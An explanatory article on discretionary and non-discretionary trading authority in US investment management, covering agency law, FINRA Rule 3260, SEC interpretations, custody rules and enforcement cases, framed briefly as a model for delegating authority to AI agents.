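# Discretionary and non-discretionary authority in investment management, and its use as a model for AI agents

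## Who decides what in an investment account

Discretionary authority allows an investment professional to choose trades in a client's account without asking about each one. Under non-discretionary authority, the professional recommends trades, and the client must approve each one before anyone places the order. The rules that bind the professional depend on which arrangement the client has agreed to.

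Suppose a client has $100,000 in an account, including $20,000 in shares of a single company. The company announces that it has lost its largest customer, and the client's adviser decides that the client should sell the shares. The client is on a flight and can't be reached. With discretionary authority, the adviser sells at once and the client finds out later. Without it, the adviser leaves a message and waits, and the client keeps the shares in the meantime, whatever happens to the price.

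AI agents are AI systems that plan and take actions with little or no human input at each step. Their designers face the same choice between having the system ask a person every time and letting it act alone within limits. They can draw on investment management's long record of written permissions, legal duties and enforcement cases built around that choice. Since 2026, AI agents have also been able to trade in retail brokerage accounts.

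The official US definitions come from Form ADV, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) form on which investment advisers register and report. Under the SEC's *Glossary of Terms* for that form, a firm has discretionary authority if it can decide which securities to buy and sell for the client, or choose other advisers on the client's behalf. The form's instructions, which RIA Compliance Consultants (2020) reproduce, describe a non-discretionary adviser as having an ongoing responsibility to pick or recommend specific investments based on the client's needs and, if the client accepts, to arrange the purchase or sale. A non-discretionary adviser of this kind therefore does nearly all the work that a discretionary one does, from watching the account to placing the order, but the client decides whether each trade goes ahead.

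### The parties and their regulators

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for clients or for itself. Its salespeople, called registered representatives, must pass an exam and register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SEC-supervised self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers. Most people call them brokers or financial advisors. The term "financial advisor" is easily confused with "investment adviser", the legal term for a person or firm that clients pay for advice on securities and that is regulated under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Advisers with at least $100 million under management generally register with the SEC and smaller ones with the states, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *Investment Adviser Industry Snapshot 2025* (2025), the trade group's yearly compilation of Form ADV data.

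Brokers have traditionally lived on commissions, which rise with the number of trades, while more than 94 percent of SEC-registered advisers offer fees based on the value of the assets they manage. Many people do both jobs. FINRA (2026) counted 331,802 people with both registrations, more than half of all registered representatives. A client who deals with one of them has to find out which role the person is acting in (FINRA, *Investment Advisers*), because the services and charges depend on it. Whether an adviser may trade without asking also depends on what the client and adviser agree. The SEC's *Investment Advisers* tells investors that the services they get will ultimately depend on the contract they negotiate.

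The custodian is the firm that holds and safeguards the client's cash and securities. It is often a broker-dealer, which also executes the adviser's trades and sends the client statements at least quarterly. In the example, the adviser sells the shares but never holds the $20,000. The cash goes into the client's account, and the sale and the deposit both appear on a statement prepared by the custodian, not the adviser.

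The power to trade in an account is separate from the power to withdraw money from it, and regulators treat the power to withdraw as more dangerous. Under the SEC's glossary, an adviser has custody if it holds client assets directly or has any authority to obtain possession of them, for instance under a general power of attorney that permits withdrawals. Advisers with custody must follow additional safeguards, which the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes as protection against theft and misappropriation. An adviser with only trading discretion can still lose the client's money through bad trades, but cannot take it.

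### Actual and apparent authority

When an adviser sells a client's shares, the client no longer owns them. The common law of agency, which in the United States is mostly state law, explains how one person's act can bind another in this way. Lawyers often start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which sets out the doctrine in short numbered rules. Agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Here the client is the principal and the adviser or broker is the agent. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) explains that the agent gains a power to change the principal's legal relations with other people, and the principal keeps a right of control throughout.

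Only a person, which in law can include a company, can be an agent in the legal sense. According to Kleinberger (2011), a machine or computer program cannot be one, even when it serves as an intermediary. DeMott and Tan likewise caution that the legal definition does not necessarily cover the instruments that people in commerce call "agents". An "AI agent" therefore does not have the legal status of an agent.

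An agent has actual authority when, at the moment of acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. Suppose a client with a non-discretionary agreement cannot be reached. The client has told the adviser to ask first, so the adviser cannot reasonably believe that the client wants a sale without being asked. This holds even if the adviser is quite sure, perhaps correctly, that the client would want to sell. Selling would breach the adviser's duty to act only within actual authority. If the shares then halved in price, the client would probably be pleased and might accept the sale afterwards (lawyers call this ratification), but the adviser would still have had no authority at the time.

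Discretionary authority also has limits. An agent must comply with the principal's lawful instructions, so if the client says never to sell a particular family holding, the adviser has to keep it. The client can also withdraw the authority at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect once the adviser has notice of it. Authority can lapse without any instruction from the client if circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree. An adviser who learns that the client needs the whole $100,000 next month for a house would be unwise to rely on last year's permission to buy speculative shares.

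Apparent authority protects third parties who deal with an agent. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes it from the similar doctrine of actual authority, which depends on the agent's reasonable belief instead of the third party's.

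The difference between actual and apparent authority matters when a client withdraws permission. Suppose the client signed a form last year giving the adviser discretion, and the broker-dealer holding the account has it on file. This morning the client emailed the adviser to cancel the arrangement and told nobody else. The adviser's actual authority ends once the adviser has notice of the email, but apparent authority continues for as long as outsiders can reasonably believe the adviser still has permission. If the adviser sends a sell order anyway, the sale may well bind the client, because the broker-dealer has no reason to doubt the form. The client's complaint is then against the adviser.

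An agent cannot create this kind of authority alone. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent, so an adviser cannot create it merely by assuring the broker-dealer that the client has agreed. DeMott and Tan allow for a case that comes close, in which the principal has made the agent the only point of contact, but even that depends on something the principal did. The broker-dealer therefore has good reason to want the client's own signature before it takes orders from someone else.

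### What asking costs and what delegating risks

Asking the client about every trade takes time, and in a moving market the delay can cost money. If the shares in the example fall by 8 percent while the client is on the flight, the delay costs $1,600, or 1.6 percent of the account. But the shares might just as easily recover, in which case the delay has saved the client from a hasty sale. The harm from waiting therefore depends on how good the adviser's judgment is, and a client who thought it no better than chance would have little reason to pay for it.

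Asking also takes the client's attention. An adviser who adjusts 30 holdings every quarter would need 120 decisions a year from a client who may have hired an adviser to avoid making them. Tight instructions written in advance are a poor substitute for discretion. In *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors Under the Law of Agency*, a paper that the fund manager Federated Investors sponsored, Sitkoff (2013) argues that markets are too unpredictable for a client to specify what the adviser should do in every situation, and that a client who tries to do so wastes the expertise they hired the adviser for.

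Discretionary authority carries the risk that an adviser may make a mistake the client would have caught, or put their own interests ahead of the client's. FINRA's *Discretionary Trading* asks investors whether they are comfortable with a broker who buys or sells without first consulting them and explaining why. The IFEC's *Discretionary accounts*, a page for investors in Hong Kong, warns that some unscrupulous managers increase their own income by trading a client's account excessively, which is known as churning, or by choosing products with higher commissions.

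Economists call this an agency problem. In Sitkoff's account, it arises whenever one person hires another to take discretionary actions that affect the first person's wealth and that the first person can only partly observe. Judging the adviser by results is a weak remedy, because a careful and loyal adviser can lose money in a falling market and, though Sitkoff does not dwell on it, a careless one can make money in a rising market. Paying the adviser a share of the gains is also a weak remedy. It brings their interests closer together, but it can tempt the adviser to chase high returns at a level of risk the client never wanted. A fee that rewards the adviser for doubling the $100,000 is therefore a bad idea for a client who will need the money for a house.

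The law mainly lets the agent act and reviews the conduct afterwards. An agent is a fiduciary, someone who owes duties of loyalty and care because they are entrusted with another person's affairs. The adviser must act for the client's benefit, may not use the position for private gain without the client's informed consent, and must show the skill of a reasonable professional. If the adviser falls short, the client can claim compensation for the loss or make the adviser hand over the profit. Sitkoff sees deterrence as the core of the scheme, since the adviser behaves well knowing that a court may later review the trade. The duties also fill gaps in the contract. Client and adviser specify the contingencies they care most about, and for the rest a court asks whether the adviser acted competently and in the client's interest.

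This argument has a weakness. If clients cannot properly observe what their agents do, a remedy that depends on clients noticing and complaining will miss some misconduct. Trades are relatively easy to observe, because each sale leaves a confirmation and a line on a statement, and FINRA urges investors to read both. But these records show only what the adviser sold and at what price, so clients cannot use them to tell an honest misjudgment from a self-interested trade.

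Requiring approval does not solve the problem either. Once off the plane, the client in the example will hear the adviser's account of the bad news and will probably agree to whatever the adviser suggests. Approval protects clients who can judge the recommendation, but it may do little except cause delay for those who cannot.

How far fiduciary duty extends is somewhat disputed. The Investment Adviser Association states that brokerage firms are not fiduciaries to their clients and are instead subject to Regulation Best Interest, the SEC rule on their recommendations to retail clients. The association represents advisers, who compete with brokers and advertise their fiduciary status, and it is describing federal regulation. Sitkoff argues that state agency law applies regardless of the federal label. On that view, a broker who is the client's agent and has discretion over the account also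 owes fiduciary duties.

### How much money advisers manage with discretion

Clients of investment advisers usually delegate trading decisions. SEC-registered advisers reported $144.6 trillion under management for 2024, and they managed 91.6 percent of it, about $132 trillion, with discretion. Clients had to approve the trades for the other $12 trillion or so. Of the 15,870 firms, 94.3 percent had discretionary authority to determine which securities to buy and sell for clients, up from 92.4 percent ten years earlier. The Investment Adviser Association's *2026 Investment Adviser Industry Snapshot Shows Continued Growth in Demand* (2026) reports 16,544 advisers, 73.7 million clients and $176.8 trillion under management for 2025. If the discretionary share stayed the same, advisers managed roughly $162 trillion with discretion that year.

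The dollar totals count some money more than once, because when one adviser places a client's assets in a fund that another adviser runs, both report them. For registered funds such as mutual funds, advisers reported $49.7 trillion in 2024, while the fund industry's own count, which removes the overlaps, was $39.2 trillion. Those funds also make up about a third of the reported total, and a mutual fund could hardly operate if its investors had to approve each trade. The 91.6 percent, which is a share of assets, is therefore a poor guide to how many individual clients have given up the final say. The totals include only accounts in which the adviser can carry out trades, with or without the client's approval, so they exclude advice that clients carry out themselves, such as a suggested mix of funds for a workplace retirement plan.

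Still, discretion has an obvious appeal for an adviser with many small clients. In 2025, advisers that focus on individuals had an average of eight employees and $424 million under management. If every client had $100,000, such a firm would have 4,240 clients, or 530 per employee. At ten minutes a call, asking every client about a single sale would take each employee about 88 hours, more than two working weeks. Real clients often have larger accounts, so the calls would take less time, but the last client called could still sell at a very different price from the first.

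The Form ADV figures also leave out ordinary accounts at broker-dealers, where the default is instead non-discretionary. A broker may generally use discretion in these accounts only if the client has authorized it in writing and the firm has approved the account for it.

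## Which decisions count as discretion

An order to trade has five parts: the security, the direction (buy or sell), the amount, the time and the price. A broker who chooses the security, the direction or the amount exercises discretion, even if the client has chosen the other two. Brokers generally don't need written authority to choose only the time or the price, provided the trade happens the same day.

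Suppose the client with $20,000 in shares of a single company, X, calls a broker. If the client says "sell all my shares in X", the broker chooses only when to sell. If the client says "sell some of my shares in X", the broker also chooses how many, and if the client says "do something about X", the broker decides nearly everything. To act on either of the last two instructions, the broker needs written authority or must call again and get the client's agreement to a specific trade.

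FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, the main rule on brokers' discretion, requires written authority for "any discretionary power" but does not define that phrase. The test comes from the rule's exemption for discretion over the price or time of a client's order to buy or sell "a definite amount of a specified security". A broker who chooses the security, the amount, or whether to buy or sell is outside that exemption.

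A trade still counts as discretionary if the client agreed only to the general strategy. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Fines Suspends Ex Rep Over Texting Unauthorized Trades* (2025) reports that Joseph Rozof placed more than 250 trades in two clients' accounts between 2022 and 2024. He had discussed a trading strategy with the clients, but not the specific trades on the days he made them. FINRA treated the trades as discretionary, and Rozof had no written authority to make them.

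A practical reason for treating time and price differently is that a broker who chooses only those can do less harm than one who also chooses the security. If X moves by 2 percent during the day, a badly timed sale of $20,000 costs the client about $400, but the client has still sold what they meant to sell. A broker who picks the security can put the whole $20,000 into something the client never wanted. In a comment to the SEC cited in the Federal Register (2019), the bank UBS similarly argued that discretion over time and price does not carry the risks of unfettered discretion. UBS has an interest in light regulation, but the argument is sound as long as the broker has to act soon.

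### Time and price discretion

A client can give time and price discretion orally. The firm need not have accepted the account for discretionary trading, and the other requirements of Rule 3260, such as a supervisor's written approval of each discretionary order, do not apply. The permission expires at the end of the business day on which the client gave it, unless the client signs and dates a specific written instruction extending it. The broker must also note the use of discretion on the order ticket, the firm's record of the order. If the client later complains about a poor price, the ticket should show that the broker chose when to trade.

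The one-day limit does not apply to institutional orders that are both "good-till-cancelled" and "not held". A good-till-cancelled order stays open until the broker fills it or the client withdraws it. A not-held order lets the broker use judgment about time and price, so the broker does not have to trade at once. An insurance company selling two million shares may need such an order, because selling them all in one day could push the price down.

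Under the definition in NASD's *Supervisory Controls* (2004), institutions include banks, insurers, registered funds, registered advisers and anyone else with at least $50 million in total assets. FINRA's *Rule 408T. Discretionary Power in Customers' Accounts*, a parallel rule that came from the New York Stock Exchange, has the same time and price exception but a different list of institutions. A company pension plan with $30 million counts as an institution under Rule 408T, although it falls short of the $50 million test.

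NASD, FINRA's predecessor, introduced the one-day limit, which took effect on January 31, 2005. It was part of a package of supervisory rules that followed the case of Frank Gruttadauria, a branch manager who misappropriated about $40 million of clients' money. NASD explained briefly that the limit would protect investors by making clear how long such an order remained pending, and that clients who wanted to give broader authority could sign a full trading authorization.

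The Gruttadauria case was about theft, so it explains the demand for closer supervision better than it explains this limit. Still, the limit makes it harder for brokers to use old conversations as an excuse. Without it, a broker who sold X without asking could point to a call three weeks earlier in which the client had agreed to sell at a good price. A supervisor would struggle to check what the client had said, let alone whether the client still wanted to sell.

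If a client gives an order at 7 p.m., the wording, read literally, ends the permission before the market next opens. FINRA (2009) proposed to fix this after brokers asked how long an oral permission lasted. Under its draft, discretion given during a trading session would last until the end of that session, and discretion given after the close would last through the next one. The draft also dropped the signed extension for ordinary clients, which made it stricter in that respect. Neither change is in the current rule. A careful broker who takes an order at 7 p.m. would therefore confirm it the next morning.

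In October 2011, a broker named Budreau settled a FINRA case over the one-day limit on time and price discretion. According to RRBDLAW, a website that summarizes such cases, Budreau used this discretion after the day the clients granted it, without their written authorization. Budreau also broke firm policy by not marking the orders in the firm's order system. When the firm found out, it sent Budreau a "Letter of Education" about the rules, which Budreau signed. The clients had given permission, so the same trades would have needed no written authority on the day they gave it.

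BrokeAndBroker's commentary *FINRA Settlement Is A Matter of Time And Price* suggests that brokers make mistakes of this kind because the older rule had no one-day limit, and industry veterans often believe they can still use the discretion on later days. That may be true of some brokers, but others could use it as an excuse.

Another broker, Gregory Barr, sold four clients' stock positions on one day in November 2013 without speaking to them that day and without written authority. He received a 10-day suspension and a $5,000 fine, according to Silver Law Group's *Former Boca Raton, Florida-based Raymond James Broker Under Investigation for Discretionary Trading*.

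### Investment discretion under the Exchange Act

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the federal law that governs brokers and exchanges, has its own definition. Under section 3(a)(35), a person exercises "investment discretion" over an account if the person:

- has authority to determine what securities or other property the account buys or sells;
- makes those decisions even though someone else may have responsibility for them; or
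- otherwise influences the account's trading in a way that the SEC decides, by rule, to bring under the Act.

Suppose a family trust names an aunt as trustee, and the aunt signs whatever trades a nephew picks. The aunt has the formal authority, but the nephew makes the decisions, so both can have investment discretion over the same account. Rule 3260 mainly requires the client to authorize discretion in writing before a broker uses it. The Exchange Act definition also covers people who make the decisions in practice, even if no form names them. This resembles de facto control, in which a broker without formal discretion controls an account in practice, although in that case the client still approves each trade.

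The two texts also differ on amounts. The Exchange Act definition covers decisions about "what securities" to buy or sell and does not mention how much. If a client tells a broker to buy shares in X but not how many, the broker is clearly outside FINRA's time and price exception, but it is less clear whether the broker has investment discretion under the Exchange Act.

### When discretion makes a broker an investment adviser

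A broker who has the client's signature and the firm's approval satisfies Rule 3260, but may still have enough discretion to count as an investment adviser. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 excludes brokers from its definition of an adviser only if their advice is "solely incidental" to their business as brokers and they receive no "special compensation" for it. A broker who fails either condition must follow the adviser rules.

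The exclusion reflects how brokers worked in 1940. They gave clients a good deal of advice, including market letters, company analyses and tax information, as part of the service that commissions paid for. Some firms also had separate departments that gave advice for a fee, much as independent investment counselors did. Congress left the advice covered by commissions outside the Act.

Discretion did not clearly belong to either category. The SEC observed in 1978 that discretionary brokerage accounts had many of the features that made the Act's protections important. Yet for many years it let brokers exercise discretion without registering as advisers, according to the law firm Marshall Dennehey's *Legal Updates for Securities* (2019).

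The SEC changed course in 2005 with a rule that exempted brokers from the Advisers Act when they charged fees instead of commissions on certain brokerage accounts. The rule also set out the SEC's view that a broker with more than temporary or limited discretion over an account was subject to the Act. The Financial Planning Association sued, and in March 2007 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC struck down the rule. The court's reasons did not concern the SEC's reading of "solely incidental", but that reading was part of the rule and was lost with it. The SEC proposed the reading again that September but did not finalize it until 2019.

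The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had meanwhile adopted much the same view in *Thomas v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Company* (2011). Clients complained that a broker had not disclosed incentives to sell the firm's own products, and argued that the firm's advice was too central to the sale to be incidental. The court disagreed, holding that advice could be important and still be solely incidental, as long as selling the product remained the main purpose of the transaction.

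The SEC's 2019 interpretation follows this approach by treating a broker's advice as solely incidental if it is connected with, and reasonably related to, a primary business of carrying out securities trades. The amount and importance of the advice do not determine whether it is solely incidental. A broker can therefore give a client a long and consequential recommendation without becoming an adviser.

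Unlimited discretion fails this test because the broker has a continuing responsibility to decide what the account should hold. The trades carry out those decisions, and the advice is no longer something the client receives while asking for a trade. The SEC calls such discretion "comprehensive and continuous" and regards the relationship as primarily advisory. This argument is persuasive for a broker who runs a whole account for years, but weaker for one who makes a single choice during a client's holiday. Several commenters disagreed about such cases. Some wanted any discretion to bring a broker under the Advisers Act, while SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, wanted to allow for temporary or limited discretion.

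The SEC agreed with SIFMA on this point and listed seven examples that would not, on their own, make a relationship primarily advisory. These examples concern only whether the broker must follow the adviser rules. Most would still require written authority under Rule 3260, because that rule has no matching exceptions.

| Discretion a broker may have without becoming an adviser | Does Rule 3260 require written authority? |
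|---|---|
| Time or price of an order for a definite amount of a specified security | Not on the day of the order |
| Isolated or infrequent trades while the client is unavailable for a limited period | Yes |
| Cash management, such as moving money between money market funds | Yes, except for certain bulk exchanges after advance notice |
| Trades to meet margin requirements or other obligations the client has specified | The rule has no exception; FINRA proposed one in 2009 for debts to the firm, if a signed agreement allowed the trades |
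| Selling specific securities at a tax loss and buying similar ones | Yes |
| Buying a bond with a specified credit rating and maturity | Yes |
| Buying or selling a security or type of security within the client's specific parameters | Yes |

The list differs slightly from the SEC's earlier version, which allowed discretion for up to "a few months" while a client was away. The SEC dropped that phrase because a few months of discretion might indicate an advisory relationship. It also widened two examples, so that tax-loss sales now include securities other than bonds and forced sales can meet obligations other than margin requirements. Discretion that fits one of the examples could still indicate an advisory relationship, because the SEC looks at all the facts of the relationship.

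A broker may also agree to review an account periodically, say every quarter, and recommend trades, but may not agree to monitor it continuously. Agreeing to periodic reviews does not allow the broker to trade without asking the client.

The SEC had little evidence about how much this would change. It had asked for data on brokers' discretionary services and received none. It believed few, if any, brokers were relying on the exclusion for accounts where they had more than limited discretion. It acknowledged that if brokers did cut back their discretionary services, clients might get worse prices because brokers would have to reach them before trading.

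### Five instructions

In each of the following cases, the client speaks to a broker by phone and has signed nothing that gives the broker discretion.

An order to "buy 100 shares of X today when the price looks right" gives the broker ordinary time and price discretion. The client has chosen the security, whether to buy or sell, and the amount. If the price never looks right that day, the broker has to leave the order unfilled and call the client again.

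A client who tells a broker to "put $10,000 into something safe" has decided to buy and chosen the amount, but has left the choice of security to the broker. One broker might choose Treasury bills and another might choose shares in an electric utility. The broker therefore needs written authority, or can recommend a specific security and wait for the client to approve it. The single purchase would probably not make the broker an adviser, though "safe" is too vague to count as a specific parameter. A request for a bond with a particular rating and maturity would fit the SEC's list better, but Rule 3260 would still require written authority because the client wouldn't have named the bond.

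An order to "sell $5,000 worth of X some time this week" probably specifies a definite amount, because the client has fixed the sum and the price determines the number of shares (100 at $50 a share, 125 at $40). FINRA's 2009 draft would have made this explicit by referring to a "definite dollar amount or quantity". But if the client calls on Monday, the broker's permission to choose when to sell ends that day, so a sale on Thursday needs either another call or a signed and dated extension.

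A client about to board a plane might say, "If there's bad news while I'm in the air, sell whatever you think best." The broker would then decide whether to sell, what to sell and how much. The SEC's list allows for this kind of short absence, so the broker would probably not become an adviser. But Rule 3260 has no exception for short absences, so the broker would still need written authority to act.

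A narrower version, "sell all my X shares if there's bad news", is harder to classify. The client has chosen the security, direction and amount, but the broker must judge whether the news is bad enough, and so decides whether to sell at all. That is probably more than a choice of time. "Sell all my X shares if the price falls below $40 today" avoids this difficulty because the client has also chosen the exact condition.

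Standing rebalancing is the hardest of the five. Suppose the client says, "Keep my $100,000 at 60 percent in this stock fund and 40 percent in that bond fund." If the client also fixes the dates, such as the first business day of each quarter, the broker only has to calculate the trades and probably exercises no discretion. If the broker chooses the dates, that choice also changes the amount traded. When the stock fund has risen by 10 percent and the bond fund has not moved, the broker must sell $2,400 of the stock fund. If the broker waits until the stock fund has risen by 20 percent, the sale is $4,800. Because the client has not ordered the sale of a definite amount, the time and price exception does not apply, and the broker should get written authority.

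This arrangement might still fall under "specific parameters" on the SEC's list, since the client has named the funds and their proportions. But it covers the whole account and has no end date, so it looks more like the continuous discretion that the SEC assigns to advisers. If the broker may also replace the funds or change the proportions, the broker is managing the portfolio and can no longer rely on the exclusion.

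## How written trading authority is given, limited, supervised and ended

Paragraphs (b) and (c) of Rule 3260 require the client's written authorization for a discretionary account, the firm's written acceptance, a supervisor's approval of each order, and frequent review of the account. They leave most of the detail to the firm.

Suppose the client with $100,000 will be at sea and unreachable for three weeks, and wants the broker to be able to act on bad news.

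### From the client's signature to the supervisor's review

The client signs a form before leaving. FINRA's Rule 3260(b) requires written authorization before the first discretionary trade, so a form signed after the client returns does not cover trades the broker has already made. Having the authorization in writing makes it harder for a broker to invent a conversation in which the client gave permission. It must also go to "a stated individual or individuals", so a colleague who isn't named cannot use it. The rule does not otherwise specify what the form must contain. One sentence giving the broker full discretion with no end date would satisfy it, so a client who wants the power to last three weeks has to write that in.

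Giving written authorization becomes a formality when the form is one of a dozen account-opening papers. A client who signs the form without reading it has still given prior written authorization.

FINRA's Rule 4512 also requires the firm to keep the dated signature of each of its brokers who may use discretion in the account, for six years after the account closes. The signature confirms the broker's identity, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Relating to FINRA Rule 4512* (2019). Until 2019 it had to be in ink, so some firms printed an electronic record, had the broker sign it and scanned it back in. FINRA came to regard the ink requirement as obsolete, and the SEC let firms use electronic signatures.

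Next, a manager accepts the account in writing. The firm can refuse at this point, for instance if the client does not seem to understand the form or the broker has a history of complaints. Rule 3260 does not require the manager to check anything in particular, and firms have long automated similar approvals. In a letter to FINRA, SIFMA (2015) cites a 2002 ruling in which NASD let software approve ordinary account applications. The system had to record which supervisor had approved its criteria, but that supervisor might never look at a particular client.

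On the fourth day of the trip, company X announces that it has lost its largest customer, and the broker sells the client's $20,000 of X. Under Rule 3260(c), the firm must now "approve promptly in writing each discretionary order entered". As that wording suggests, the approval can come after the order. A supervisor who thinks the sale was a mistake usually can't prevent it, but can have the firm compensate the client and can stop the broker from repeating it. A supervisor who spends one minute on each of 300 discretionary orders a day needs five hours, and one who approves them in a batch is hardly checking them at all.

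The supervisor also has to know which orders to check. FINRA's *Discretionary Accounts and Transactions* (2009) notes that the New York Stock Exchange's rule requires the order ticket to identify a discretionary order, and that an SEC recordkeeping rule is similar. A dishonest broker can get around this by recording the trade as the client's own idea. The trade then skips the approval step, and the firm has to rely on its review of the account or on the client reading the trade confirmation.

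Supervisors review the account for patterns that no single order reveals. Selling X after bad news is sensible, but a supervisor should ask questions if the broker buys X back on Thursday and sells it again on Monday. Rule 3260(c) requires reviews "at frequent intervals" without defining "frequent", and it names only one problem, trading that is excessive for the client's finances. A reviewer who only counts trades could therefore miss a broker who put the whole account into one stock with a single order.

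FINRA applies stricter rules to options, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a certain date. An option can lose its whole value in weeks, and a client who sells options to others can lose more than the account holds. Under FINRA's options rule, the client's written authorization must specifically mention options. A Registered Options Principal, a supervisor with a special qualification, must accept the account and review it frequently. Unless the firm has computerized surveillance for these reviews, that supervisor must also approve and initial each discretionary order on the day the broker enters it.

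### What each document permits

A client who will be at sea for three weeks needs only a limited trading authorization, which lets the broker trade but not withdraw money or securities. A full power of attorney usually permits both trading and withdrawals, and may also let the holder sign contracts or pay bills for the client. It suits someone who expects a long illness, but it gives a broker far more authority than is needed to sell some shares.

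A client who hires an investment adviser for the long term usually also signs an advisory agreement, the contract that sets the adviser's tasks and fees. The investment guidelines, often attached to that contract, specify which assets the adviser may buy, how much of the account may go into one company, whether the adviser may borrow, and what the client wants to avoid.

| Document | Can the holder trade without asking? | Can the holder withdraw money? | Typical limits |
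|---|---|---|---|
| Limited trading authorization | Yes | No | Few, apart from the ban on withdrawals |
| Full power of attorney | Yes | Usually | Whatever the client writes in |
| Advisory agreement with guidelines | Yes, if it grants discretion | Usually only the adviser's fee, if the client agrees | Permitted assets, concentration, borrowing, the client's own restrictions |

The client signs an advisory agreement so that the adviser knows what the client wants, and a trading authorization so that the custodian, which holds the assets, knows whose orders to accept. The custodian may never see the client's guidelines. If the adviser places an order that breaks them, the custodian will probably carry it out, and the trade may bind the client through apparent authority.

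According to SIFMA, the normal practice is to authorize the adviser's firm, which then tells the custodian which of its employees may place orders. This is convenient when staff change, but it gives the client less control over who makes the decisions than Rule 3260, which requires the client to name the individual.

### A sample mandate

The client is back from sea and has hired an adviser to manage the $100,000 account, which still contains $20,000 of X in this version of events. A short mandate might read:

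1. The adviser may buy and sell investments in the account without asking the client about each trade.
2. The money is for the client's retirement in about 15 years. The client can accept a fall of a quarter in a bad year, but does not want to speculate.
3. The adviser may buy US-listed shares, US Treasury bonds, and funds that hold either of these. The adviser may not trade options or sell short.
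4. No purchase may bring one company's shares above 10 percent of the account. The existing holding in X may stay, but the adviser may not add to it.
5. The adviser may not borrow against the account.
6. The adviser may not buy shares in tobacco companies.
7. The adviser may not move money or securities out of the account.
8. The client may end this authority at any time by writing to the adviser and the custodian.

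Suppose the adviser wants to use cash in the account to buy $8,000 of shares in Y, a US-listed maker of medical equipment. If the account holds no shares in Y, the purchase brings Y to 8 percent of the account and is within the mandate. If the account already holds $6,000 of Y, the same order brings Y to 14 percent and is outside the mandate. Whoever checks the limit therefore needs to see the account's holdings as well as the order.

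Price changes can also take a holding past a limit. If the $8,000 of Y grows to $13,000 and nothing else changes, Y is 12.4 percent of the account. The adviser has not broken clause 4, which only limits purchases. A clause reading "no company may ever exceed 10 percent" would force the adviser to sell, perhaps at a bad time and with a tax bill. Either version can be reasonable, but the mandate should make clear which one the client wants.

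Clause 2 is vaguer than clause 4 and harder for a computer to check, but it is still needed. An adviser could put 10 percent of the account into each of ten tiny mining companies and still satisfy clauses 3 to 7, while plainly speculating with the client's retirement money.

### Why withdrawal is a separate power

A dishonest adviser who can only trade has to profit indirectly, for instance by making needless trades that earn commissions, while one who can also withdraw money can simply take it. Keeping the assets at another firm, the custodian, also gives the client a second record. The custodian has little reason to overstate the adviser's results, so the client can use its statement to check what the adviser reports.

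The boundary is not sharp, because every purchase takes cash out of the account. This does little harm with most listed securities, since the custodian pays only when the securities arrive (delivery versus payment). An investment in a private company that the adviser secretly owns is more dangerous, because the client may get a worthless certificate in return for the cash.

A broker's firm often holds the client's assets as well as trading them, so it has to separate custody from trading internally. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-64* (2009) describes thefts from client accounts by employees, outside advisers and others who claimed to act for the client. Several used forged letters of authorization. Some employees diverted account statements to a post office box and sent the client fabricated ones. Firms must therefore have written procedures for withdrawals. A sensible one is to call the client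 on a number already on file before wiring money to a new account.

For investment advisers, the main safeguard is the SEC's custody rule. It generally requires an adviser with custody of clients' money and securities to keep them with a qualified custodian, either in a separate account for each client or in accounts that the adviser holds as agent or trustee. The *Custody Rule Modernization Model Framework* (2025), a white paper on holding crypto assets, lists insured banks and broker-dealers among the institutions that qualify. In 2009, the SEC noted that most advisers already left their clients' assets with such a firm, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Tightens Adviser Custody Rules*.

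### Madoff and the 2009 custody changes

Bernard Madoff's firm was a broker-dealer as well as an adviser. It chose the trades, supposedly carried them out, held the assets and produced the statements. The statements showed steady gains from trades that never took place. Madoff put clients' deposits in a bank account and used them to fund other clients' withdrawals. The fraud collapsed in December 2008, when clients asked for more money than was left. Their statements then showed a total of about $65 billion, most of it invented profit.

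Reading their statements carefully did not help the victims of Madoff's fraud, because every statement came from Madoff. An honest outside custodian would have made the fraud very difficult, because its own statements would have shown that the shares did not exist.

The SEC proposed changes to the custody rule in May 2009, expressly in response to Madoff and the alleged fraud at Stanford International, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule Under the Advisers Act* (2009). It adopted them that December. The amended rule required advisers with custody to undergo a yearly surprise examination, in which an independent public accountant verifies the clients' assets, and to have a reasonable basis for believing that the custodian sends clients quarterly statements. Previously, an adviser could send the statements itself if it had surprise examinations, as Reinhart's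 *SEC Amends Custody Rules for Registered Investment Advisers* explains.

If the adviser or an affiliate is the custodian, the adviser also needs an accountant's report on its internal controls. The SEC requires that accountant to be registered with, and regularly inspected by, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator. That requirement matters because Madoff's auditor was a tiny firm whose accountant later pleaded guilty to fraud.

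The first draft of the SEC's custody rule would have required surprise examinations even for advisers that had custody only because they deducted their fees from client accounts. The SEC dropped this from the final version, which took effect on March 12, 2010, according to National Law Review's *SEC Adopts Madoff Inspired Custody Rules Investment Advisers*. That seems reasonable, because a client can spot an inflated fee on the custodian's statement. The larger compromise is that one firm may still both choose the trades and hold the assets if it accepts the extra checks.

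The SEC (2023) later proposed a broader "safeguarding" rule, under which discretionary trading authority would have counted as custody. This had some logic, since an adviser can misuse a purchase to get money out of an account. But the great majority of advisers have discretion, so nearly all would have had custody, including those who could not withdraw money. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

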